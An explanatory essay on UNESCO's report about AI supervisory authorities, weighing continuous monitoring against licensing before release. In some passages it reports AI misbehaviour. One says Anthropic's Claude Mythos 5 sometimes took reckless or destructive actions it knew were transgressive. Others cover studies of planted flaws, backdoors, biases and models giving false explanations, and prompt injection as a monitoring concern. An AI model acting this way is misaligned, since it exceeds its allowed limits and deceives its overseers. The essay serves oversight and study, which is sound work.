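# UNESCO's report on building capacity in AI supervisory authorities

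## The report and the authorities it is written for

UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* is a collection of eight papers on how public bodies can oversee artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published it in November 2025 as part of an EU-funded project with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), which regulates telecoms networks and digital equipment. It is written for supervisory authorities, which are public bodies with legal power to check that AI systems follow the rules and to act when they do not. Much of the collection concerns the EU AI Act of 2024, which requires every member state to have such authorities.

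The collection drew press attention in January 2026, mostly for arguing that regulators cannot govern AI by checking a system only once, before it goes into use. It says they must also keep watching systems afterwards and learn from what they see.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

A bank may use software to decide who gets a loan. The software compares an applicant's income, debts and payment history with the records of past borrowers to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Older systems use a simple statistical formula whose weights an auditor can read. Newer ones use machine learning, which finds patterns in the data without anyone specifying them. SME Finance Forum (2026), summarising work from Spain's central bank, reports that machine learning improves predictive accuracy by up to 20%. It also lists as drawbacks that the decisions are hard to explain and that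 the model may perpetuate bias.

A customer turned down by a bank's AI system cannot tell whether it refuses people like her more often than it should. A supervisory authority can find out, because it can demand the documentation, examine the test results and investigate her complaint. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy and wrote the last paper in UNESCO's collection, adds two less visible tasks. Authorities interpret what legal standards mean for a given system, and they issue guidance so that firms know what to expect.

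Under the AI Act, each country names one or more market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act for systems on the market. For a bank's lending software, this is by default the financial supervisor that already oversees the bank. This makes sense, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, finds that the risks of AI in finance are largely the ones financial authorities already worry about, including credit risk, faulty models and the treatment of consumers. These authorities are probably less familiar with discrimination by statistical models.

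The provider, which is the firm that develops the system and may be the bank itself, checks the system before the authority does. Before anyone sells or uses the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside inspector. Once the system is in use, the provider must also collect and review data on how it performs, which is called post-market monitoring.

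Suppose the model was trained on loans made while interest rates were low. When rates rise, a habit that used to signal trouble, such as relying on an overdraft, becomes common among people who still repay, but the model keeps rejecting them. If many of them belong to one ethnic group, the rejections may amount to unlawful discrimination, even though nobody has changed the software. This is an example of drift, a change in a system's performance or results after release because its data, users or setting have changed.

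If the refusals breach fundamental-rights law, the provider must report a serious incident, a category that also covers deaths and grave harm. The authority can then order a correction, take the system off the market or impose a fine. But first the provider has to notice the problem or a customer has to complain. The collection's best-known paper differs from a model of supervision based on documents and occasional audits in how much it would have the authority observe directly in the meantime.

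### The AI Act's risk classes

The Act sets duties according to what a system is for, and one bank could meet all of its classes in a single building.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so the bank may not run software that infers its employees' emotions from their webcams. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Fines for breaking a ban can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

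The next class is high-risk systems. It covers a list of sensitive uses, including sorting job applicants and, as SME Finance Forum notes, scoring individuals' credit. It also covers AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Most of the Act's duties apply to this class, including conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports. The duties take effect in stages, and the timetable for high-risk systems has been in dispute since 2025.

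The bank's customer-service chatbot faces lighter requirements. Under the Act's transparency rules, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The bank's email spam filter is subject to almost no requirements. The Act expressly excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring entry on its high-risk list, even though a false alarm can lock a customer out of her account.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large systems that firms use to build chatbots and other products. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules, so national authorities mostly deal with the products.

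### From a recommendation to a report

UNESCO's work on AI supervision starts from its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in November 2021. It sets out values and principles and gives policy guidance in eleven areas. Unlike the AI Act, it is not binding. By late 2023 UNESCO was helping more than fifty countries apply it, according to RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023).

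That statement marked the launch, in The Hague on 5 October 2023, of a project called "Supervising AI by Competent Authorities". The European Commission's *Commission supports the Netherlands in setting up national Artificial Intelligence supervision system* (2023) describes the request that led to it, in which the Dutch authority RDI asked for help building a system to supervise AI. The money came from the Technical Support Instrument, the Commission's main programme for giving member states expert help with reforms. The AI Act was still in its last legislative phase, so RDI was preparing to supervise under a law whose text was not yet final.

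As RDI set it out, UNESCO's part was to survey how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervised AI, write case studies, collect good practices and train officials. The work ran from December 2023 to December 2025.

The training used two sets of practice cases. *Enhancing Governance Use Cases For Supervisory Authorities* (Fernandez, 2024) contains the first set of ten, including Zen Employ, AI Credit, StopFire, RemoteExam and Vote Guard. Officials review a case, answer general questions and then additional ones, and finish by considering broader lessons. Each case includes a list of legal provisions against which they can check their answers. Yannic Duller and Angelica Fernandez wrote the second set in 2025, and both later helped edit the collection. RDI's download page, *UNESCO publicaties* (10 December 2025), offers both sets and the collection.

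More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person, according to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, the project's official summary. Of those who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs and expectations. Neither figure measures whether the officials now supervise AI better.

The collection grew out of a one-day meeting at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 28 May 2025. SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for artificial intelligence, announced the meeting as a forum for exchange among peers, with brief opening remarks followed by open discussion. The programme, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists six of the collection's eleven authors as speakers. It also lists people who did not write papers, including officials from the European Data Protection Supervisor and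 the Swedish telecoms regulator. The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data governance, sent one person to speak, and another wrote its paper. The collection is therefore a set of essays on the day's themes rather than a record of what the participants agreed.

UNESCO's calendar notice for the meeting had announced a final report under a different title, "Operationalising Pathways for AI Supervision". At a second roundtable on 30 September, a panel discussed AI impact assessments, according to a participant from Politecnico di Torino. Because there were two roundtables, the published subtitle includes "1st" to credit the insights to the first alone.

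The imprint gives November 2025 as the publication date, which must mean the last days of the month, since Rotenberg's footnotes cite web pages he consulted on 28 November. UNESCO's digital library holds the collection under the document code SHS/REI/EAI/CAAI/2025/PR and the record number pf0000396637. The European Commission links to that record, and the Italian research foundation Astrid also hosts the full text.

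### The eight papers

Two terms recur in the list below. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop or test a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A policy lab is a joint project in which authorities, firms and researchers work out how existing rules apply to a new technology. The papers are listed in the order UNESCO printed them.

| Author and institution | Paper | Main argument |
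|---|---|---|
| Kevin Zandermann, Tony Blair Institute | *The OBSERVE Framework* | Authorities need permanent teams and live data to judge what AI systems do in use; OBSERVE is his seven-part plan for this. |
| Fabio Seferi, Antonino Rotolo and Marco Billi, EUSAiR (an EU project on sandboxes) | *EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI* | Countries should build sandboxes in modules, link them to existing EU test sites and recognise each other's results. |
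| Lucas Costa dos Anjos, Brazilian data protection authority | *Institutional Experimentalism for AI Supervision* | Sandboxes achieve little unless the authority also changes its own skills and habits. |
| Lorrayne Porciuncula, Datasphere Initiative | *Regulatory Sandboxes for AI as Tools for Trust* | A sandbox earns trust through its design, from a clear purpose at the start to an evaluation at the end. |
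| Håkan Burden and Susanne Stenberg, RISE (a Swedish research institute) | *Building AI Capacity Is Teamwork* | Authorities learn by working with innovators, as in two policy labs on smart ships. |
| Tereza Zoumpalova, The Future Society | *Supervising Guardrails for Responsible Innovation* | Supervision should rest on incident reporting and on firm bans. |
| Carlos Moreira Antunes, Portuguese National Cybersecurity Centre | *From Silos to Synergy* | Regulators split up AI oversight out of habit; they should follow a technology through its whole life. |
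| Marc Rotenberg, Center for AI and Digital Policy | *Supervising AI through Cooperation among Competent Authorities* | Authorities must share incidents, methods and guidance, with help from GNAIS, the global network that UNESCO convenes. |

Only two of the eight papers, the Brazilian and the Portuguese, come from inside a regulator, and Anjos notes that he writes as an academic and does not speak for his authority. The others come from think tanks, advocacy groups, a research institute and an EU project. The editors commend the authors for writing from experience, which is fair for those who have run sandboxes or policy labs. Zandermann's paper, by contrast, proposes a design for institutions based on precedents in banking, medicine and aviation, and he reports no trial of the whole plan by any AI regulator.

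### Whose claim is whose

A press summary of 9 January 2026 presented the collection's argument as UNESCO's own, although its parts come from different sources. The argument is that regulators cannot govern AI with a single check, so they should watch systems continuously and learn from them through observatory units, monitoring and sandboxes.

Zandermann writes that "certification at a single point in time cannot guarantee ongoing AI safety." He also proposes observatory units, teams inside a regulator that gather evidence on systems in use and can trigger enforcement. He uses the term "interpretative supervision" for the regulator's continuing work of judging what a system's behaviour means in law and in context. Several contributors to the collection advocate sandboxes, but one of them, Anjos, spends much of his paper warning regulators against treating them as a cure-all.

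The editors' introduction is the part of the collection that comes closest to stating UNESCO's own view, and it is much more general. It calls for institutions that "learn continuously" and cooperate across sectors and borders. The only view it attributes to all the chapters is that supervision and innovation support each other. It takes no position on certification, but mentions that traditional audits can fall short when systems are complex and adaptive.

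UNESCO's imprint states that the ideas in the report are the authors' and "do not commit the Organization", and a second notice says the same for the European Union, which funded it. The concluding remarks add that the collection is not meant to prescribe uniform solutions. These notices match the contents, although publishers print such notices routinely. Burden and Stenberg, for example, describe a Swedish passenger ferry with autonomous systems that was certified through established principles together with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the new design is safe enough. They want to add to certification and do not suggest that it is obsolete.

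In introducing Zandermann's paper, the editors describe continuous interpretation approvingly and call for supervision with built-in learning and monitoring. A hurried reader could mistake this for an endorsement by UNESCO, so the press had some excuse. Member states adopted the 2021 Recommendation, but they have not adopted this text, and it places no duty on any authority. Zandermann cites one source for the sentence on certification, a 2025 paper by Pavel Dolin and colleagues on monitoring AI in digital health.

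## The case for continuous supervision

Zandermann's paper for UNESCO discusses certification as part of a longer argument that starts from aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers can specify an aircraft in full, trace how a fault in one part leads to a failure in another, and set a standard for each part. A regulator who checks the aircraft against those standards knows roughly what it will do. Zandermann argues that this approach does not work for AI. A machine-learning system takes its behaviour from its training data, often in ways its developers cannot trace, and its outputs are probabilistic, so nobody can specify in advance everything it will do.

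Safety is also harder to define for AI than for aviation. People agree on what a plane crash is, but they disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, and their views change. A system that satisfies the public today could fall short in five years even if it develops no faults.

An output's meaning also depends on its setting. A supervisor may see a medical system's recommendation as a probability score, while a doctor has to consider treatment standards and the patient's safety. Supervisors cannot determine from documents whether such an output is acceptable, so Zandermann calls for interpretative supervision for as long as the system is in use. He does not expect them to understand every parameter of a model.

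Later research on language models supports his point about context. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a test of two models with the same scaffold (the software and instructions around a model). On one measure, the scaffold raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left the other's unchanged. A supervisor therefore learns little about a bank's product from a certificate for the language model it is built on.

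Many AI systems, probably including most credit-scoring models, stay fixed between updates, so Zandermann overstates when he writes that AI systems evolve continuously with new data. His argument still holds, because drift affects fixed models too.

### The seven parts of OBSERVE

The O in the acronym OBSERVE stands for observatory units. Each unit would bring together engineers, lawyers and specialists in the field concerned, such as lending. They would collect results from benchmarks and simulated attacks, along with user complaints, and decide whether an anomaly in the data amounts to a breach of the law. A financial regulator's unit might look for drift in loan approvals during a downturn. A transport regulator's unit might find clusters of near misses in data from self-driving cars and issue a safety order before a crash happens.

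Zandermann insists that these units should be able to open investigations, order repairs and suspend unsafe systems themselves, rather than serve as a back office. An analyst who must first persuade another department to act can lose months while an unsafe system keeps running.

Behavioural monitoring would supply much of the units' data. High-risk systems would report on their own operation to the authority, either periodically or continuously, through what Zandermann calls telemetry pipelines. (Whether an authority may lawfully demand live data is a separate question.) He sorts the indicators into four clusters:

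- **Fairness:** how outcomes differ between legally protected groups.
- **Robustness and reliability:** how far performance falls when the data shift or someone attacks the system.
- **Manipulation and integrity:** whether the system deceives people, spreads misinformation or obeys hidden instructions that an attacker has slipped into its input.
- **Systemic and market risk:** whether many systems fail together, and whether one provider has become too dominant.

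The systemic cluster is the best reason for an authority to hold its own data. A bank can check its own rejections but cannot see that ten competitors are turning down the same people. Monitoring produces alerts but carries no sanction in itself, and the observatory unit decides how to respond. Zandermann also wants staff to be able to add indicators as new risks appear, without a change to the regulations.

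The S stands for stakeholder networks, which are needed because no authority can employ an expert in every field that AI touches. These networks would connect supervisors with professionals such as doctors and financial analysts, with AI specialists, with ethicists and social scientists, and with legal scholars. In return, the experts would get anonymised case data, access to test environments and public credit for their work. They would have only an advisory role. To stop firms from capturing the networks, Zandermann proposes term limits, rotating appointments and declarations of interests. In his summary, he also promises a place for civil society and affected communities, but neither is among the four groups he describes, so a rejected borrower, for example, would have to rely on others to represent her.

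Officials would use evidence libraries to record how a system failed, how they assessed the failure, what remedy they ordered and whether it worked. The next official with a similar case could then avoid a remedy that had already failed, and firms could expect similar treatment for similar faults. The AI Act already provides for an EU database in which providers register high-risk systems, and Zandermann would add incidents and supervisory responses to it. His model from medicine is VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of more than 30 million reports of adverse drug reactions.

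Responsive frameworks let an authority adjust how closely it supervises a system. The law would set outcomes, such as fairness and robustness, and leave firms some freedom in how to reach them. An authority could try out a new product in a regulatory sandbox, increase its scrutiny as risks grow, or run a stress test, which simulates extreme but plausible conditions. Zandermann would use monitoring data to choose which systems to stress-test, giving priority to those that are widely used, have critical effects on society or trigger repeated alerts.

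The V, for values integration, is the vaguest part. Authorities would assess how systems affect people's autonomy, dignity and trust, guided by the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. Citizens could challenge automated decisions about them, and the public would periodically review how the authority interprets its standards. Zandermann does not say who would carry out the assessments or what would happen if a system did badly.

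The final part, early warning, covers systems not yet in use. Staff would scan research papers, patents, published code, investment and company disclosures for signs of new capabilities, then work through what those capabilities could do to a payments network, for example. Zandermann would like UNESCO, the OECD or the G7 to pool this work internationally. He also suggests legal protection for firms that volunteer information about risks. An early warning would give an authority time to prepare but would not give it grounds to act against any particular firm.

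### What a small authority would get

Zandermann expects authorities to build all this in stages. An authority with few resources would appoint someone to lead on AI, keep a simple case library and join international peer networks. One with moderate resources would add a small observatory unit, basic monitoring tools and groups of outside experts. Only the best-resourced authorities would run full real-time monitoring and stress tests, and lead international work on early warning.

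This order is sensible, since a data feed is useless to an office with nobody to read it. But it means the authorities with the fewest resources would start without continuous supervision. Even with better records and contacts, they would still learn about a biased lender mainly from complaints.

Zandermann concedes that authorities will be short of money, data and access to proprietary systems. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge and may treat it as a trade secret, so he expects "sustained negotiation over access". This is hard to reconcile with his wish for units that can suspend a system, because an authority that has to negotiate for evidence will struggle to act quickly. He describes the plan as a scaffold that each country should adapt, and gives no staff numbers or costs for any level.

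### A worked example: a lender's approval rates

In a fictional example, a lender's system handles 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, around the time of certification. Six months later it handles another 1,000 from each.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At certification | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| Six months later | 58% | 44% | 14 points | 0.76 |

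As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators look more closely at a ratio below 0.80. EU law has no fixed threshold, but an authority could use one as an alarm. With the threshold at 0.80, the lender passes at certification and sets off the alarm six months later.

The authority should then ask whether chance could explain the gap. A standard test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. At six months the lender approves 51% of all applicants, so the standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.14 is 6.3 times the standard error. If both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, a gap at least that large would occur less than once in a billion samples.

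The lender passed certification with a 6-point gap that, by the same test, was already hard to put down to chance. The gap was 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 0.7% of the time. An alarm for any statistically significant gap would have gone off on the first day.

To find out whether something has changed since certification, the authority has to test the gap's 8-point growth. All four approval rates are uncertain, so this figure has a larger standard error, about 3.1 points. The growth is 2.56 standard errors from zero. If the true gap had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time, so an alarm set to a 1% false-alarm rate would narrowly miss it. The gap has probably widened, with a plausible range of about 2 to 14 points.

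None of this establishes discrimination. Perhaps a rival lender stopped serving people on low incomes, and those who moved to this lender came mostly from group B. Officials would need to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts. If a gap remained, its legality under EU equality law would depend on whether the lender was pursuing a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but penalising people for overdrafts that no longer predict missed payments would be much harder to defend. The lender may also not record ethnicity, in which case nobody can draw up the table.

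### Forty false alarms a month

The problem gets harder with scale. Suppose an authority monitors 200 systems, with 20 indicators for each, and checks them all every month. At a 1% error rate, it can expect 200 × 20 × 0.01 = 40 false alarms a month, even if every system is working as it should. If the checks were independent, a faultless system would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

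Suppose also that ten real problems arise in a month and the tests catch all of them. Officials would face about 50 alarms, four-fifths of them false. At two working days per alarm, the false ones would keep about four people busy full time.

A stricter error rate of 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about four a month but miss more real problems. If the fictional lender's gap had truly widened by 8 points, samples of 1,000 would trigger the 1% alarm only about half the time, and the 0.1% alarm less than a quarter of the time. Larger samples would catch such changes more often, so big lenders are easier to monitor than small ones. The authority could also wait for an indicator to fail two months in a row, which would remove most false alarms but leave a real problem in place for another month.

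Zandermann writes that the challenge is extracting a signal rather than collecting data, and he wants staff to work out whether an anomaly is noise, drift or an attack. But he does not estimate how many anomalies they would face. An authority that adopts his plan would do well to first estimate how many alarms its staff can investigate, then choose indicators and thresholds that produce no more than that.

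### Banking as a model

Much of Zandermann's confidence comes from finance. He wants AI authorities to use supervisory technology, or suptech, which is software that helps supervisors collect and analyse data about the firms they oversee. He also points to bank stress tests, in which a regulator works out whether each bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. By his account, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, pioneered these tests after the 2008 crisis, and they have since become a permanent part of financial regulation. An AI version might simulate corrupted training data or a coordinated cyberattack.

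Stress tests are a good precedent for his responsive frameworks, but a weak one for live monitoring. Regulators run them periodically, on hypothetical events, without needing a constant stream of data. Stress tests also have an agreed measure, because accounting and banking rules define capital in great detail. Fairness has no comparable measure. If approval rates at the fictional lender had fallen from 60% and 54% to 30% and 25%, the gap would have narrowed from 6 points to 5, while the ratio would have worsened from 0.90 to 0.83. Two officials could then disagree about whether the lender had become fairer.

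Zandermann compares live monitoring to the real-time indicators of financial stress that central banks follow. Those indicators typically draw on public market prices, but a feed on loan decisions would come from the supervised firm itself, which has an interest in how the numbers look.

Banks' ordinary reports on their loans and capital are a closer match. They are compulsory, use common definitions and arrive at fixed intervals. Zandermann's plan allows for periodic reporting as well as continuous feeds, and a quarterly report on approval rates would only modestly extend what financial supervisors already do. With it, they would probably catch the fictional lender within a few months.

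His examples from AI itself are less like a live feed. Singapore's AI Verify is a government-backed testing scheme that lets companies show they meet certain principles. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. Both may help a firm check its own work, but neither lets a regulator observe systems in daily use.

### Do regulators need to see inside the model?

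Zandermann also tells regulators to stop waiting for scientists to decode how AI models work inside. Researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out what a neural network's neurons and circuits do. He argues that total transparency is an impossible standard that could paralyse regulators, and that they can judge a system's behaviour without it.

His main evidence is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), in which Hendrycks and Hiscott review a decade of disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to drive a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a large model, but those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which break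 a model's activity into components meant to be readable, did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful requests. DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

But Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models through representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They have a stake in this method, which they say they use in their own work. Their article supports Zandermann's case against basing regulation on neuron-by-neuron decoding, but it doesn't justify ignoring a model's internals altogether.

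Zandermann's use of the "XAI 2.0" (explainable AI) manifesto is less well supported. He presents it as the decisive statement of a turn away from mechanistic interpretability. But the published version, Longo (2024), calls mechanistic interpretability "a promising approach" to understanding generative models, though one whose good results so far came from small models and toy problems. The manifesto also appeared before most of the 2025 debate that Zandermann describes. His footnote to the sentence introducing the manifesto cites DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders instead.

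Zandermann takes five qualities of a good explanation from the manifesto and assigns them to the parts of OBSERVE: context-based, falsifiable, actionable, interdisciplinary and multi-faceted. "Context-based" seems to be a slip for "concept-based", the manifesto's term for the explanations he describes, which use ideas people understand instead of highlighted pixels. More importantly, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a preprint by Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), treats these qualities as open research problems. Falsifiability, for example, lacks a clear standard for when an explanation is wrong, according to the preprint. An authority cannot build a quality into its routines if researchers do not yet know how to test for it.

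The manifesto does support Zandermann's broader point that different people need different explanations. Longo and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know why the bank turned her down, and a regulator, who wants to know whether the system is fair. They also warn that an employer could discriminate against job applicants and avoid detection by offering barely plausible explanations. Supervisors therefore have a reason to examine outcomes as well as firms' explanations.

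Hendrycks and Hiscott were answering the optimism of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that can diagnose problems even in advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought it was too early for the law to require such scans, because nobody could say exactly what it should require. He asked instead for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He and Zandermann are closer on what regulators should do now than their rhetoric suggests.

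Since then, such methods have become part of some companies' checks before release. Amodei describes an early exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. By April 2026, Anthropic was including a section on model internals in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff used sparse autoencoders, the technique DeepMind had downgraded a year earlier, to look for internal patterns linked to deception or cheating, and then read the transcripts in which those patterns were strongest.

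In June, Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Ordinary tests can reveal reckless actions, but they are much less able to distinguish mistakes from knowing violations, which a regulator might well treat differently.

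Controlled experiments have produced more modest results. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently give a false one.

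When the model's explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside it. When the explanations were missing or false, the best tools, which measure how strongly each piece of information affects the decision, improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, a method meant to map a model's steps, gave no reliable benefit.

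Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions the auditor has already seen, and V is the model's explanation. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If the tool adds no such information, the gain is zero. An authority should therefore compare any interpretability tool with what its staff could learn by questioning the system. The experiment is structured like a lending decision, but its models are small and its rules are simple, and the researchers expect real audits to be harder.

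*How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of deliberately planted biases, suggests that the success of methods for examining a model's internals can also depend on the kind of bias. An AI auditor tried to uncover biases in 163 candidate models built around clinical tasks. All three such methods helped it find racial bias, but one of them, which steers a model by altering its internal activity, lowered the auditor's recovery score for age bias by 0.21. A supervisor who had approved that method based on the race results would have made age discrimination harder to find.

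Others think regulators cannot do without these methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) questions whether outside testing alone can find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only in particular circumstances. This is a serious objection to relying on behavioural monitoring. A data feed records only what a system has already done, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not show up in any of Zandermann's four clusters.

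The same paper acknowledges that the tools demand deep expertise and that companies keep many of the most powerful models closed. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) calls interpretability a requirement for auditable systems, but it proposes starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models and trying out circuit-level audits with regulators. A well-funded authority could reasonably take on that work, but it gives other authorities no reason to delay supervising what systems do.

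Supervision needs to continue even when the supervisor has access to a model's internals. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of new information about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had to revise its judgment despite having full access to its own models, and a regulator with far less access should expect to do the same.

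Zandermann is right that authorities can begin without a complete account of how models work, but he is too quick to treat the research as a dead end. He also overlooks an option available for many credit-scoring systems, which is to use models that people can understand by design, such as decision trees. Longo recommends these whenever possible. Some scholars hold that opaque models perform only marginally better, although the work from Spain's central bank put the gain in predictive accuracy at up to 20%. A financial supervisor could ask a bank to show that the gain on its own loans is large enough to justify an opaque model. With a readable model, officials would still need data on approvals to notice that group B was falling behind, but they could find the cause by reading the model's rules.

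## The case for approval before release

An authority that monitors a lender learns of a biased model only after the lender has turned people away. Supporters of approval before release would make the lender prove that its model is fair before using it on applications. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme in which a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its use and open to correction. A public body examines the evidence and grants or refuses a licence.

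### What a licence would change

Legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some injuries are too serious for money to repair later, and that a large company may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Acting after release can also cause harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but many users had come to rely on the products and were distressed to lose them. A regulator can avoid this harm by refusing a product before release, when no one relies on it yet.

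Licensing also makes the company bear the consequences when evidence is missing. Zandermann expects authorities to spend a lot of time negotiating with companies for access to their systems. Under a licensing law, a company that withholds its test data cannot sell its product.

Firms would know when they had met the requirements. A bank with a licence knows that it may use its model, and so do its investors. Under interpretative supervision, the same bank could satisfy the authority this year and hear next year that the authority now understands fairness differently.

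Malgieri and Pasquale also think licensing suits underfunded regulators, because the provider has to prove its case and licence fees can pay for the staff who check it. But licensing may not reduce the number of staff needed. The imaginary authority in the earlier example supervised 200 systems and received about 50 alarms a month, enough to occupy five people. If it licensed those systems instead, renewed each licence every four years and spent 30 working days on each review, it would need about six. The 30 days are a guess. Quicker reviews would require fewer people, but the reviewers would miss more problems.

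The scheme could keep the burden manageable by starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as using systems that affect more than a million people. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that size is a poor guide to risk, since a start-up that scores students can do a lot of damage.

Licensing can also separate good and bad uses of the same technique. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that used machine learning to detect signs of Parkinson's disease in how people moved a mouse while using a search engine. An authority could license a clinic to use this for early diagnosis and refuse a firm that wanted to discriminate against the people identified. For credit scoring, Malgieri and Pasquale suggest licensing systems whose providers show testing bodies that the systems do not use forbidden characteristics such as ethnic origin. The fictional lender would probably pass that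 test, because its model relies on overdrafts and does not need data on ethnicity.

### The paper behind the contrast with aviation

Zandermann relies heavily on *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) to contrast AI with older technologies. The paper supports his premise that nobody can specify a deep-learning system the way engineers specify an aircraft.

Judge and colleagues draw a different conclusion from it, though. Aviation and nuclear power succeeded by delegating oversight to an expert agency, and they write that this model "should not be wholly discarded". They expect AI governance to need licensing, compulsory disclosure about training data and models, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). They also want a capacity for rapid intervention, which Zandermann's observatory units would provide. Their paper largely argues for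 adapting the kind of regulation used for aircraft while researchers try to build AI systems that could pass it, though Zandermann's footnotes alone could give the impression that it opposes such regulation.

Stuart Russell, one of the three, also makes the demand in public. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants AI developers to meet the same "proof of safety" requirements as makers of other high-stakes technologies. By Russell's own account of deep learning, no developer of a large language model could give such a proof today, so the demand, taken literally, amounts to a moratorium on those models.

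### Approval for the largest models

In the United States, the debate in 2026 has mostly concerned the largest general-purpose models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug review. The White House later softened the idea, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes pre-approval. June's executive order set up a voluntary evaluation. Its text rules out reading it as a licensing regime, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out.

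Amodei, who in 2025 had asked only for disclosure rules, went further that month in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed compulsory testing modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with a large testing staff can meet requirements that a smaller rival can't, but it doesn't affect whether the tests would catch dangerous models.

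Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal under which the evaluator could not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the pre-emption of other laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors needed for testing. Amodei's scheme would also need those methods, thresholds and assessors, because an agency must decide what a model has to do to pass before it can reject one.

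*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments meeting a minimum standard, as with new drugs. It argues that this approach, applied simplistically, fits the most advanced models badly because the product is difficult to define, its potential harms are deeply uncertain, and its risks may be transmissible, whereas a drug mostly affects the person who takes it. These objections are much weaker for a credit-scoring model, which has one purpose and fails in well-understood ways. Drug-style approval may therefore suit the systems on the AI Act's high-risk list better than the models that prompted the American debate.

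Approval also gives officials power over companies they may dislike. The Cato Institute warns of political retaliation, especially against products that can create expressive content. But officials can use such power without a licensing law. In June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would probably leave officials less discretion than they have when they act informally.

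*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

### How the AI Act checks a system before release

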